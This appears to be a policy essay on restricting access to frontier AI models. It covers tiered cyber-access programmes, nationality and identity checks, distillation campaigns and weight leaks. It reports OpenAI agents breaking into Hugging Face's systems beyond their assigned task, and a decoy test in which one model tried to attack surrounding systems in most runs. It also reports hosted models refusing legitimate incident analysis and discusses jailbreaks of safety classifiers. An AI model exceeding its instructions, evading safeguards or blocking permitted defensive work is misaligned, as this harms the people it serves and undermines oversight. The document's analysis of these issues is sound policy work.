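Delay can also favour companies that are already ahead. Pilz and colleagues expect the first developer of a new ability to face less competition, or even hold a monopoly, until others catch up. The developer may keep some of that advantage afterwards if customers have built their products around its service. A company that sells hosted access while withholding the weights earns money from the delay, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) support domestic regulation but accept that heavy rules can entrench incumbents.

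Staged release also benefits the early users. A large bank that gets a model before its competitors can use it to repair its software and, unless the terms forbid it, to build new products. A small firm may never get early access. OpenAI's negotiations with GPT-2 partners were slow and detailed, and institutions with lawyers can handle such negotiations more easily.

Solaiman and colleagues suggest vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, as some genetics databases do. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. The board would also protect auditors, who might otherwise soften their criticism for fear that the developer would exclude them next time. The June order lets the developer and the government choose, so it doesn't protect auditors in this way.

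Admitting more partners makes the process fairer but increases the risk of a leak. If each partner held a copy of the weights and had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with 20 partners and 87% with 200. Hosted access avoids most of this risk because the partners never have the file. A developer can therefore include small hospitals and little-known researchers much more safely while the weights remain on its own servers.

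## The case for different access for different users and uses

A staged release usually ends with everyone using the same model. Some developers now keep lasting differences in access between users instead, because the ability to find software flaws helps both a hospital's security team and the criminals who attack hospitals. Most countries have both defenders and attackers, so a user's location is weak evidence of what they will do with an answer.

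A rough rule shows why the user matters so much. Let p be the chance that the person sending a request means harm, H the extra harm they could then do with the answer, and B its benefit to an honest user. The provider should answer if

p × H < (1 − p) × B

Suppose, for illustration, that H is 1,000 times as large as B. The provider should then answer a request only if fewer than about one in 1,000 senders is malicious. If one in 100 members of the public who send the request is an attacker, the provider should refuse, even though this turns away 99 honest people. If only one in 10,000 approved users is an attacker, the provider should answer the same request. A filter based only on the wording of a request could not treat the two groups differently.

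An attacker can also steal an honest user's account, which raises p. Vetting programmes therefore check login security as well as identity.

### One model behind two sets of safeguards

Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on this reasoning. The most important difference between them is their classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers while the main model works. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answered it instead, and the user got a notice.

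Anthropic sorts security requests by how likely they are to be harmful. Asking for a chain of exploits, each a piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw, is clearly dangerous. Asking for the flaws in a program is ambiguous, since defenders and attackers both need to find them. Fable 5's classifiers block both kinds of request, along with some that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider than at any earlier launch, knowing that it would frustrate honest users.

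The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards. A minor jailbreak may unlock only the requests that are probably harmless, but a universal jailbreak would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Outside testers seeking rewards found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, though Anthropic disclosed at the launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also found that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, but nobody tried to evade them in that experiment.

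A week before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards both strong and precise enough to release such a model generally. Fable 5's release avoided this problem largely by using less precise safeguards.

The loss is clearest in biology. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy researchers need these predictions because they use harmless viruses to carry genes into cells, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at the task without specific training for it. Anthropic responded by sending most biology and chemistry requests on Fable 5 to the older model, so a gene therapy laboratory lost the better model for much of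 its main work. Such a laboratory would barely affect the average of under 5% of sessions rerouted, because most customers do other things.

Anthropic planned a separate programme for these researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the hacking safeguards. Access would depend on the use as well as the user, since a biologist's credentials don't justify giving them a tool for breaking into networks.

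### From Project Glasswing to open applications

Mythos was not available to the public at first. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Without credits, Mythos Preview cost $125 per million output tokens (pieces of words), about three times Mythos 5.2's price of $40.

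On June 2, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to its Mythos model, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, and each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on their software would do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

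Choosing partners this way makes good use of a few places, because one supplier's repair protects all its customers. But Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the best tools. Even if only 200,000 needed them, Glasswing would have reached one in 1,000.

In August, Anthropic began offering more defenders the results of Mythos 5's work without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and list flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit, which removes much of the risk. However, an attacker could still scan a copy of widely used free software to learn about flaws in other people's systems.

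Since October 6, security teams have been able to apply for three tiers of access, and Glasswing's members are moving to the highest. The current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keep the original design, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that they are the same underlying model.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began with wider access than Anthropic. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February, and in April the company added tiers that gave stronger tools to users who passed stricter identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's much narrower release of Mythos Preview.

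OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the tiers differ. A user asks for working code that exploits a published flaw, to check that a repair works. The public version of GPT-5.5 refuses, while the version for vetted defenders writes the code. The user then asks to try the code on a live website. The vetted version refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for a smaller group, writes a tool to do it.

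The last request is legitimate only if the user has permission to attack that website. OpenAI requires this permission. But a user's identity is much easier to check than their purpose, and an approved tester could still lie about a target.

In August, OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers of Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often they completed advanced requests, such as getting round a login or chaining exploits:

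- GPT-5.6 Sol for the public: 1.5%
- GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue: 2.0%
- GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red: 95.0%

Blue removes the filters around the model but not the refusals that OpenAI trained into it, so it barely helps with these requests. It may still help with the work OpenAI intends it for, such as code review and malware analysis, which the test did not measure. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber fulfilled a test request for a Mac program that bypasses password prompts and decrypts browser cookies. Both professional testers and thieves might need such a program.

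OpenAI became more cautious as its models improved. It rated Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking ability and at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the version for ordinary customers refuses such work. OpenAI also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so even users who never apply for an access programme can get different treatment.

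OpenAI first released its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers in November, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026). Anthropic, meanwhile, had started to accept individual applicants. The two companies' access systems were very different at first but became similar.

### Who gets in, and what the provider can take back

The table compares the tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as of December 2026, with the two that OpenAI introduced in August.

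| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Main checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Defense | Organisations and individuals | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Identity, description of work, login security |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Also staff background checks, controlled devices, evidence of testing work |
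| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Finding flaws, investigating attacks, checking repairs | Identity, account security, legal declarations |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Vulnerability research, testing exploits | The same kinds of check, with approval for more advanced work |

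Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and physical damage in every tier. If it sees a violation, it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. If an organisation in one of the higher tiers exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces on Anthropic's developer platform lose access until it is back within the limit. But a testing firm that loses access still has any exploits it has already written.

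Monitoring makes the ability to withdraw access useful, and Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data. Some organisations with an existing exemption can use the programme without data retention, which leaves less evidence if someone abuses their access.

Both companies also control whether customers can pass their access on to others. In June, OpenAI barred approved users from putting these models into products for their own customers. By August it was letting firms such as IBM and Cisco do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic reviews each of these services separately and doesn't yet accept products whose customers can prompt the model directly.

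Country is still one piece of evidence in these decisions, whereas the June order made nationality decisive. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an applicant's legal environment and the risk that a government could compel access among the factors. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Deciding who gets access to their models gives Anthropic and OpenAI a good deal of power over the cybersecurity industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also need access to models. Published criteria limit this power a little, though Anthropic still makes the final decision about its own program. For instance, a small testing firm without the usual accreditation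 can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier with a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Strict safeguards can seriously hinder cyber defenders. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. When the company tried to analyse the intrusion with hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own machines.

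The likely difficulty is that an investigator has to show the model the attacker's commands and ask what they do, which can look a lot like planning an attack. Other defenders have had similar trouble to Hugging Face. Axios reported in August that many were getting high refusal rates from leading models. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

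This case is good evidence that false refusals can do harm when help is urgently needed, but it does not show how often they do. The fact that GLM 5.2 answered does not mean it was better at the analysis than the hosted models would have been without their filters. The case also does not justify removing the filters for everyone, because an intruder could send similar requests.

Vetted access is the obvious remedy, but it only helps a company that has it before the attack. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, which is very slow during an intrusion. Providers could approve likely victims in advance or offer an emergency review. An open-weight model is a useful backup because a company can use it without approval and keep confidential logs in-house. But a rural hospital may not have the hardware or staff to run one.

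The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, which were being tested on their ability to turn known flaws into working exploits. This is the more awkward part of the incident for supporters of vetting, because no malicious customer was involved and no identity check would have stopped the agents. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped them.

OpenAI later built a simulation with decoy targets to see whether its models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. So a trustworthy user can still cause harm if a model exceeds its instructions, and vetted users get fewer safeguards. OpenAI advises these users to run security work in isolated environments and monitor the agents' actions.

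### Tiers of release or rules on use

Anthropic and OpenAI designed these arrangements for their own models. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants a more general system. In *Beyond the Binary*, its researchers Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose tiers of release in which a model's openness depends on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure. A model with modest abilities could have public weights, while a more dangerous one would be available only through hosted or vetted access.

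The alternative is to leave the release alone and regulate what people do with the model. The EU AI Act does this for uses it classifies as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. The companies that supply and use such systems have duties such as keeping records and arranging human oversight, whichever model they build on. (The Act also has separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models.)

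Rules on how AI is used work well for hiring. Regulators can identify the employer and order changes, and rejected applicants can complain. Restricting the underlying model would make little sense, since people also use the same model to write letters and summarise meetings.

Legal penalties work much less well against hacking. Breaking into a hospital's network is already a crime, and the people who do it hide their identities. Punishment also comes after the damage, so it is a poor substitute for prevention if the harm is catastrophic. Tiered release acts earlier, but it burdens every honest user the provider cannot tell apart from an attacker.

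Release tiers and rules on use can work together. Tiers make most sense for a few abilities that someone could use in secret to cause severe harm, while rules on use make most sense for risky work that organisations do openly. Vetted access already combines the two, because users accept limits on what they may use the model for and the host can watch for violations.

### What survives publication

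Most of these limits stop working when a developer publishes the weights, because they depend on the provider's servers. A downloaded model receives only text, so it cannot verify a user's claim to be an authorised tester. The developer also has to choose one set of trained refusals for everyone, and skilled users can remove them.

Rules on use still apply to downloaded models, since an employer who screens applicants with one has the same legal duties as an employer who pays for a hosted model. Licence terms still have some force against companies with a reputation or assets to lose, but neither rules nor licences do much to stop a criminal with a private copy.

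Researchers in 2025 and 2026 also worked on safeguards that are harder to remove from the weights. One approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. This can withstand more fine-tuning than an ordinary refusal, because the model has no hidden knowledge to recover. But someone with the missing material can still train the model on it or include it in a prompt.

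Filtering is more promising for specialised biology than for hacking. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning, which would be hard to remove without ruining the model for ordinary programmers. Filtering also withholds the same knowledge from vaccine researchers as from terrorists. A developer could partly solve this by publishing the filtered model's weights and keeping a complete version on its own servers for vetted researchers.

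## Can access to a hosted model be limited by country or nationality?

A host can refuse any request, but it has to decide using what it knows about the sender. National limits on hosted models rely on four facts: the user's location, the user's citizenship, where a company is registered, and who ultimately owns it. These can each involve a different country. For example, a Chinese engineer in Toronto might work for a company registered in Singapore with a Japanese parent. She would have access under OpenAI's country list but would have been excluded under the June 2026 order. Under Anthropic's ownership rule, she would have access now but would lose it if a Beijing company bought her employer.

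| Limit based on | What the provider can observe | What it has to take on trust | What stricter checking costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | The internet address of each request, the billing country | That the connection starts where the user is | Little money, but it inconveniences travellers |
| Nationality | Nothing, until the user shows a document | That the person who showed the document is the one using the account | A check on every user, a store of passport images, and the users who refuse |
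| Place of incorporation | The company's name, address and registration number | That the applicant really acts for the company | A search of a public register |
| Ultimate ownership | Shareholders named in public filings | Private shareholdings and side agreements | Staff time, confidential documents and some large customers |

### Location, registration and ownership

Location is the easiest to check, because every request comes with an internet address and a host can block a whole region. This stops people who don't try to get around it, but RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported in September 2025 that some people in China were using ChatGPT and Claude although neither was available there.

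A company's place of registration is almost as easy to confirm. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an organisation may have to give its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying needs a government photo ID. But a company's registration reveals little about who controls it. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that a growing number of subsidiaries in Singapore help their Chinese parent companies get around controls.

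Ownership is closer to what a government worries about, but it is much harder to establish. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company in Luxembourg, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the shares gives the Beijing company 36% of the Singapore firm, well under Anthropic's 50% threshold, yet it controls the firm through the holding company. Anthropic's announcement of the rule covers this case with general wording about control, but doesn't explain how to assess such a chain. The provider also has to discover the chain, and many countries' registers don't show who ultimately owns a private company.

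Checking who owns a large customer can be worth the effort, since one investigation covers thousands of employees. It can also cost the provider revenue if the owners turn out to be barred. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions.

### Why Anthropic could not check nationality in June

Anthropic received the June 12 order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday. Anthropic later said that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

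Nationality rarely changes, so a host could check each user's once, store the result, and then cut off foreign nationals within minutes of an order. Anthropic had no such records on June 12, and the 90 minutes that Spencer Fane says it had were too little time to check its users.

Anthropic had some of the means to check users' identities. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reports that Anthropic announced in April that it was working with Persona Identities, a company that compares a photo of a user's ID with a live selfie. On June 8, four days before the order, Anthropic updated its privacy policy to allow such checks in certain circumstances from July 8.

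Those checks would not have been enough, because they establish a person's identity but not their citizenship. Gizmodo points out that driving licences in most US states don't show citizenship, and that foreigners on visas can get them. A US passport would prove citizenship, but many Americans don't have one. A foreign passport doesn't rule out US citizenship, since its holder may also be American.

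The number of users is also a problem. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Hypothetically, if 200 million people each needed a check costing $1, the total would be $200 million. If 5% of the honest users refused, or failed because of a blurry photo or an expired document, 10 million people would lose access.

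A rich company could bear these costs and spread the checks over months. Access through other companies' products is a more lasting obstacle. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that a limit on foreign nationals may apply to internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents that pass requests to the model. If a bank in Chicago connects its help desk to Claude, for example, Anthropic sees the bank's account but not the nationality of the employee who is typing.

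Anthropic could make the bank responsible by contract. American defence contractors already track which employees are foreign, so this is possible, but most businesses have never had a reason to. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to map which foreign employees and contractors could reach the two models directly or indirectly. A small firm that uses a dozen products with AI inside them may not know which model each product runs on.

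Anthropic did not reopen Fable 5 to Americans during the 18 days the restriction lasted, which suggests that the short notice was only part of the problem. This is weak evidence, though, because Anthropic was negotiating to have the order lifted and had little reason to build a nationality check it hoped never to use. The government itself approved access by organisation rather than nationality when it first eased the order on Mythos 5.

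A provider could probably check the nationality of people with their own accounts, if it had several months and accepted losing some of them. For everyone else, the provider would have to rely on its customers' records. To be ready for a sudden order, it would also have to collect citizenship documents from all its users in advance, even though an order would never affect most of them.

### The identity checks that followed

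Anthropic and OpenAI now ask more users to prove who they are. Neither company has adopted a general rule on nationality, and most of these checks have other purposes.

Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations that want its most advanced models through the API to verify themselves with a person's physical ID, according to ifeng's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (2026). Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. In January 2026 OpenAI also began estimating the age of ChatGPT users from their behaviour, and adults whom the system takes for minors must prove their age. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) notes that OpenAI learns only that the user is an adult. A nationality check could work the same way, with an outside company reading the passport and giving the provider a yes or no.

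Anthropic also uses triggers. Huxiu expected checks on users who run agents on complicated tasks, and listed export controls among the pressures behind the new policies. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, denied that the change was connected to the order and said it applied to a small subset of users.

Anthropic's latest regional policy took effect on November 12. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that eligibility depends on where users are and who owns their company, and that access from an unsupported region can lead to an identity check. Some users said they lost their accounts after verifying with a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude. These reports are anecdotal, and the closures may have had other causes. If Anthropic did treat the passports as evidence of location, they were poor evidence, because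 millions of Chinese citizens live abroad.

Checks like these reduce users' privacy even when they work. Persona holds the IDs and selfies, and Anthropic can look at them when needed, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on them. But Gizmodo reports that Discord, a chat service, dropped a plan to use Persona after researchers found Persona comparing users' biometric data with government watchlists. When the checks spread in June, some Chinese commenters said they might as well switch to a model on their own computer. A provider can no longer monitor users who switch.

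### Resold accounts and distillation

An identity check shows who opened an account, but someone else may use it. This matters most for distillation, which requires far more answers than one person would ask for. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's terms barred all three from buying access, so they relied on resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and replaced those that Anthropic closed.

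Anthropic then tightened verification for the student, security research and start-up programmes that people had often abused to open such accounts. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of a later, larger campaign that collected more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5.

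That comes to about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy office worker might send. A limit on each account would therefore have annoyed honest customers and done little to stop the campaign. To detect a campaign like this, the host has to notice that thousands of accounts are working on the same thing.

OpenAI has restricted resale more directly. From November 20, it required approval for outside services that give their users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). OpenAI can investigate this smaller number of businesses more carefully than millions of individual users, but it still has to trust the businesses it approves to know their own customers.

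The US government made its most detailed accusation in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies alleged that Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, partly through a grey market in access. They also alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, Anthropic's regional limits and its safeguards against distillation both failed to keep out a well-known competitor.

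In the advisory, the agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until late September 2025, and R1 had come out that January. DeepSeek did publish later versions of both R1 and V3, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The general charge is better supported than this entry, because Anthropic had separately described campaigns by four of the six companies.

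Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the companies responded to requests for comment. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them.

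Chinese officials had given a fuller answer in private, at talks in Chengdu in July. US Commerce Department officials warned them that some of this activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation itself isn't illegal, and American companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's complaint is about false accounts and broken terms of service.

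### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as calling theft through distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

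Both sides in this argument have something to gain. If Chinese laboratories owe their success to American models, their progress doesn't show that American chip controls have failed. Anthropic, which supports those controls, has made this argument. Chinese developers would naturally prefer that their own engineering get the credit.

The more than 300 documents that Reuters reviewed show that distillation is widespread in China, but not how much it contributes. They also show how useful a small collection of answers can be. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, used GPT-4o mini to translate them, and produced 10,750 examples for further training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can reuse it for training.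 But Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities and doesn't remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

"Part of the reason" is therefore the safest reading. A perfect national limit on hosted access would slow Chinese laboratories, perhaps considerably, but would not stop them.

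### Keeping everyone out or making access expensive

No limit will be perfect, so its purpose matters. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* compares controlling access to AI with preventing fraud. A bank keeps its card business open even though some fraud gets through, and tries to keep the losses small and catch people who steal a lot. Reddie likewise thinks safeguards should aim to make misuse harder, since eliminating it is unrealistic.

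Some invented numbers show how far apart these aims are. Let q be the share of barred attempts that a filter stops, and suppose that each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. Then:

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − qⁿ

If every attempt costs c, whether or not it succeeds, the average cost of a successful one is c / (1 − q).

| Share of attempts stopped | Chance that at least one of 20 succeeds | Cost of each success, compared with no filter |
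| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 1 times |
| 90% | 88% | 10 times |
| 99% | 18% | 100 times |

A filter that stops 90% of barred users is close to useless against 20 determined people if a single answer, such as a crucial step in making a biological weapon, is enough to do the harm. But the same filter would limit a company that wants 10 million answers to a million, or make it pay ten times as much.

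Real attempts aren't independent, which makes limits less effective. Once a reseller finds a way through, all its customers can use it. A large company may also tolerate a tenfold price if the alternative is years of research. For some purposes, a tenth of the data is enough. A laboratory that asked for 50,000 answers and got 5,000 would have as many as the Shanghai researchers started with.

Limits on volume look more promising when a laboratory needs a steady supply of a model's answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that does this wants fresh answers from each new model, which gives the provider another chance to cut it off each time. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according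 to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Losing access would not undo what a finished model had already learned, but the company's next model could fall behind.

Checking IDs can make it harder to obtain many accounts, even though it can't guarantee who is using them. Under a rule like OpenAI's, verifying 25,000 organisations within 90 days would take 25,000 different IDs. The nationality on those IDs matters much less than their number, because an American can sell an account as easily as anyone else.

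Hosted access also leaves records. Anthropic says it traced the three campaigns it disclosed in February to particular laboratories with high confidence, and that it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. A provider can use such evidence to close related accounts and warn competitors, and American officials could raise it with China. Its value as a deterrent is less clear. Anthropic publicly named MiniMax and Moonshot in February, but seven months later the agencies accused both again, Moonshot over a model that had not existed in February.

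Anthropic's published totals cover only the campaigns it noticed, so they can't show what share of barred use its limits prevent. The growth from 16 million exchanges to 28.8 million suggests that the measures it had by early 2026 were too weak to keep a large company from collecting data in bulk, but it doesn't show that stronger measures would fail.

The agencies recommend better detection and more sharing of evidence between companies. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which would make the data they collect less useful without revealing that they have been caught. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing. If a provider with 100 million honest users wrongly suspected one in 1,000, it would mislead 100,000 people, four times the number of accounts in the Alibaba campaign. An open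 refusal reveals more to a distiller, but an honest customer can appeal against it.

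## Do leaked or published weights make national limits futile?

A company that distils a hosted model has to collect its answers a few at a time, but anyone who gets hold of the weights has the whole model at once. This is the main reason people give for thinking that national limits on AI models are futile. Their argument has four premises:

- Copying a file of weights costs almost nothing.
- One copy outside the limit is enough, because its holder can copy it for everyone else.
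- Anyone who has the weights can use the model.
- Once the weights are out, no developer or government can do anything about how people use them.

If all of these are true, a national limit lasts only until the first leak. The US Commerce Department accepted much of this reasoning in the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced published one, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. Each time a developer anywhere published a larger model, the rule could have exempted more closed models.

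I accept the premise about copying almost entirely. Whether the other three are true depends on how the weights got out, who has them and how large the model is.

### Publication and leaks

Once a developer publishes a model, anyone with one copy can cheaply make more. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. A national condition in the licence, such as Llama 4's exclusion of Europeans, then restricts only people who choose to obey it.

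A government can still stop developers under its control from publishing weights. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government's choices matter more here than the US government's. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi Jinping called in a July speech both for openness and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

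Weights can also leak from people who had permission to hold them. Meta announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. A week later, on March 3, someone posted a link to a copy on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing the files over BitTorrent.

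Mistral had a similar experience in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's hosted models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model. A watermark can help a developer identify which customer leaked a file, which might make the next customer more careful, but it can't undo the leak.

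Neither leak required any hacking. The leaks are good evidence that vetting recipients is a poor way to contain weights, but they are little help in judging how much harm a leak does, since neither model was especially dangerous.

### The number of holders

The risk grows quickly with the number of organisations that have a copy. Let n be the number of holders and p the chance that any one of them leaks the weights in a given year. If the holders are independent of one another, then:

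chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose again, for illustration, that p is 1%. The chance of at least one leak within the year is then about 5% with 5 holders, 39% with 50 and 87% with 200. With 50 holders, the chance rises to 63% over two years. To keep the yearly chance below 10% with 50 holders, p would have to fall from 1% to about 0.2%.

Many real holders run the same software, so a single flaw could expose them all. Because their leaks would tend to happen together rather than fully independently, the chance of at least one leak is somewhat lower than the formula gives. But nobody knows the true value of p, and a few careless holders could easily raise the average.

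Customers with hosted access never have the model's weights, so Anthropic could serve hundreds of millions of people without increasing the number of people or companies that hold a copy. The important number is how many sites host the weights, counting the developer's own data centres and those of any cloud company that keeps a copy.

The nationality of the people who send requests to a model does not affect the risk that a holder will leak its weights. If an American developer serves customers in Kenya from a data centre in Ireland that already has the weights, that risk stays the same. Installing a copy in Nairobi raises it a little, as much as installing another copy in Ohio with the same security would. Governments that want a model on servers in their own country, perhaps for privacy or to avoid depending on a foreign company, are therefore asking for something riskier than access over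 the internet. A government that mainly fears leaks should limit where copies are stored and require their holders to protect them well.

### Theft

Weights can be stolen even when customers are careful. The standard study of weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown software flaws, and described five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. They concluded that no company could yet reliably stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Doing so would take new research, several years and help from national security agencies.

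RAND recommended that laboratories keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them, as the leak formula also implies. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had put over 100 security controls in place for its strongest model at the time, including a second person's approval for some sensitive actions. But the company designed these controls mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and didn't claim that they would stop a sophisticated insider or a determined state.

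Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are such large files, this would slow a thief down. If a thief could send out only one megabyte per second without setting off an alarm, a 2-terabyte model would take 23 days to steal. The limit would not stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026. The closest cases involved other secrets. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data-centre software while working with Chinese firms. In 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took details of the company's technology, but reportedly did not reach the systems where it built its models.

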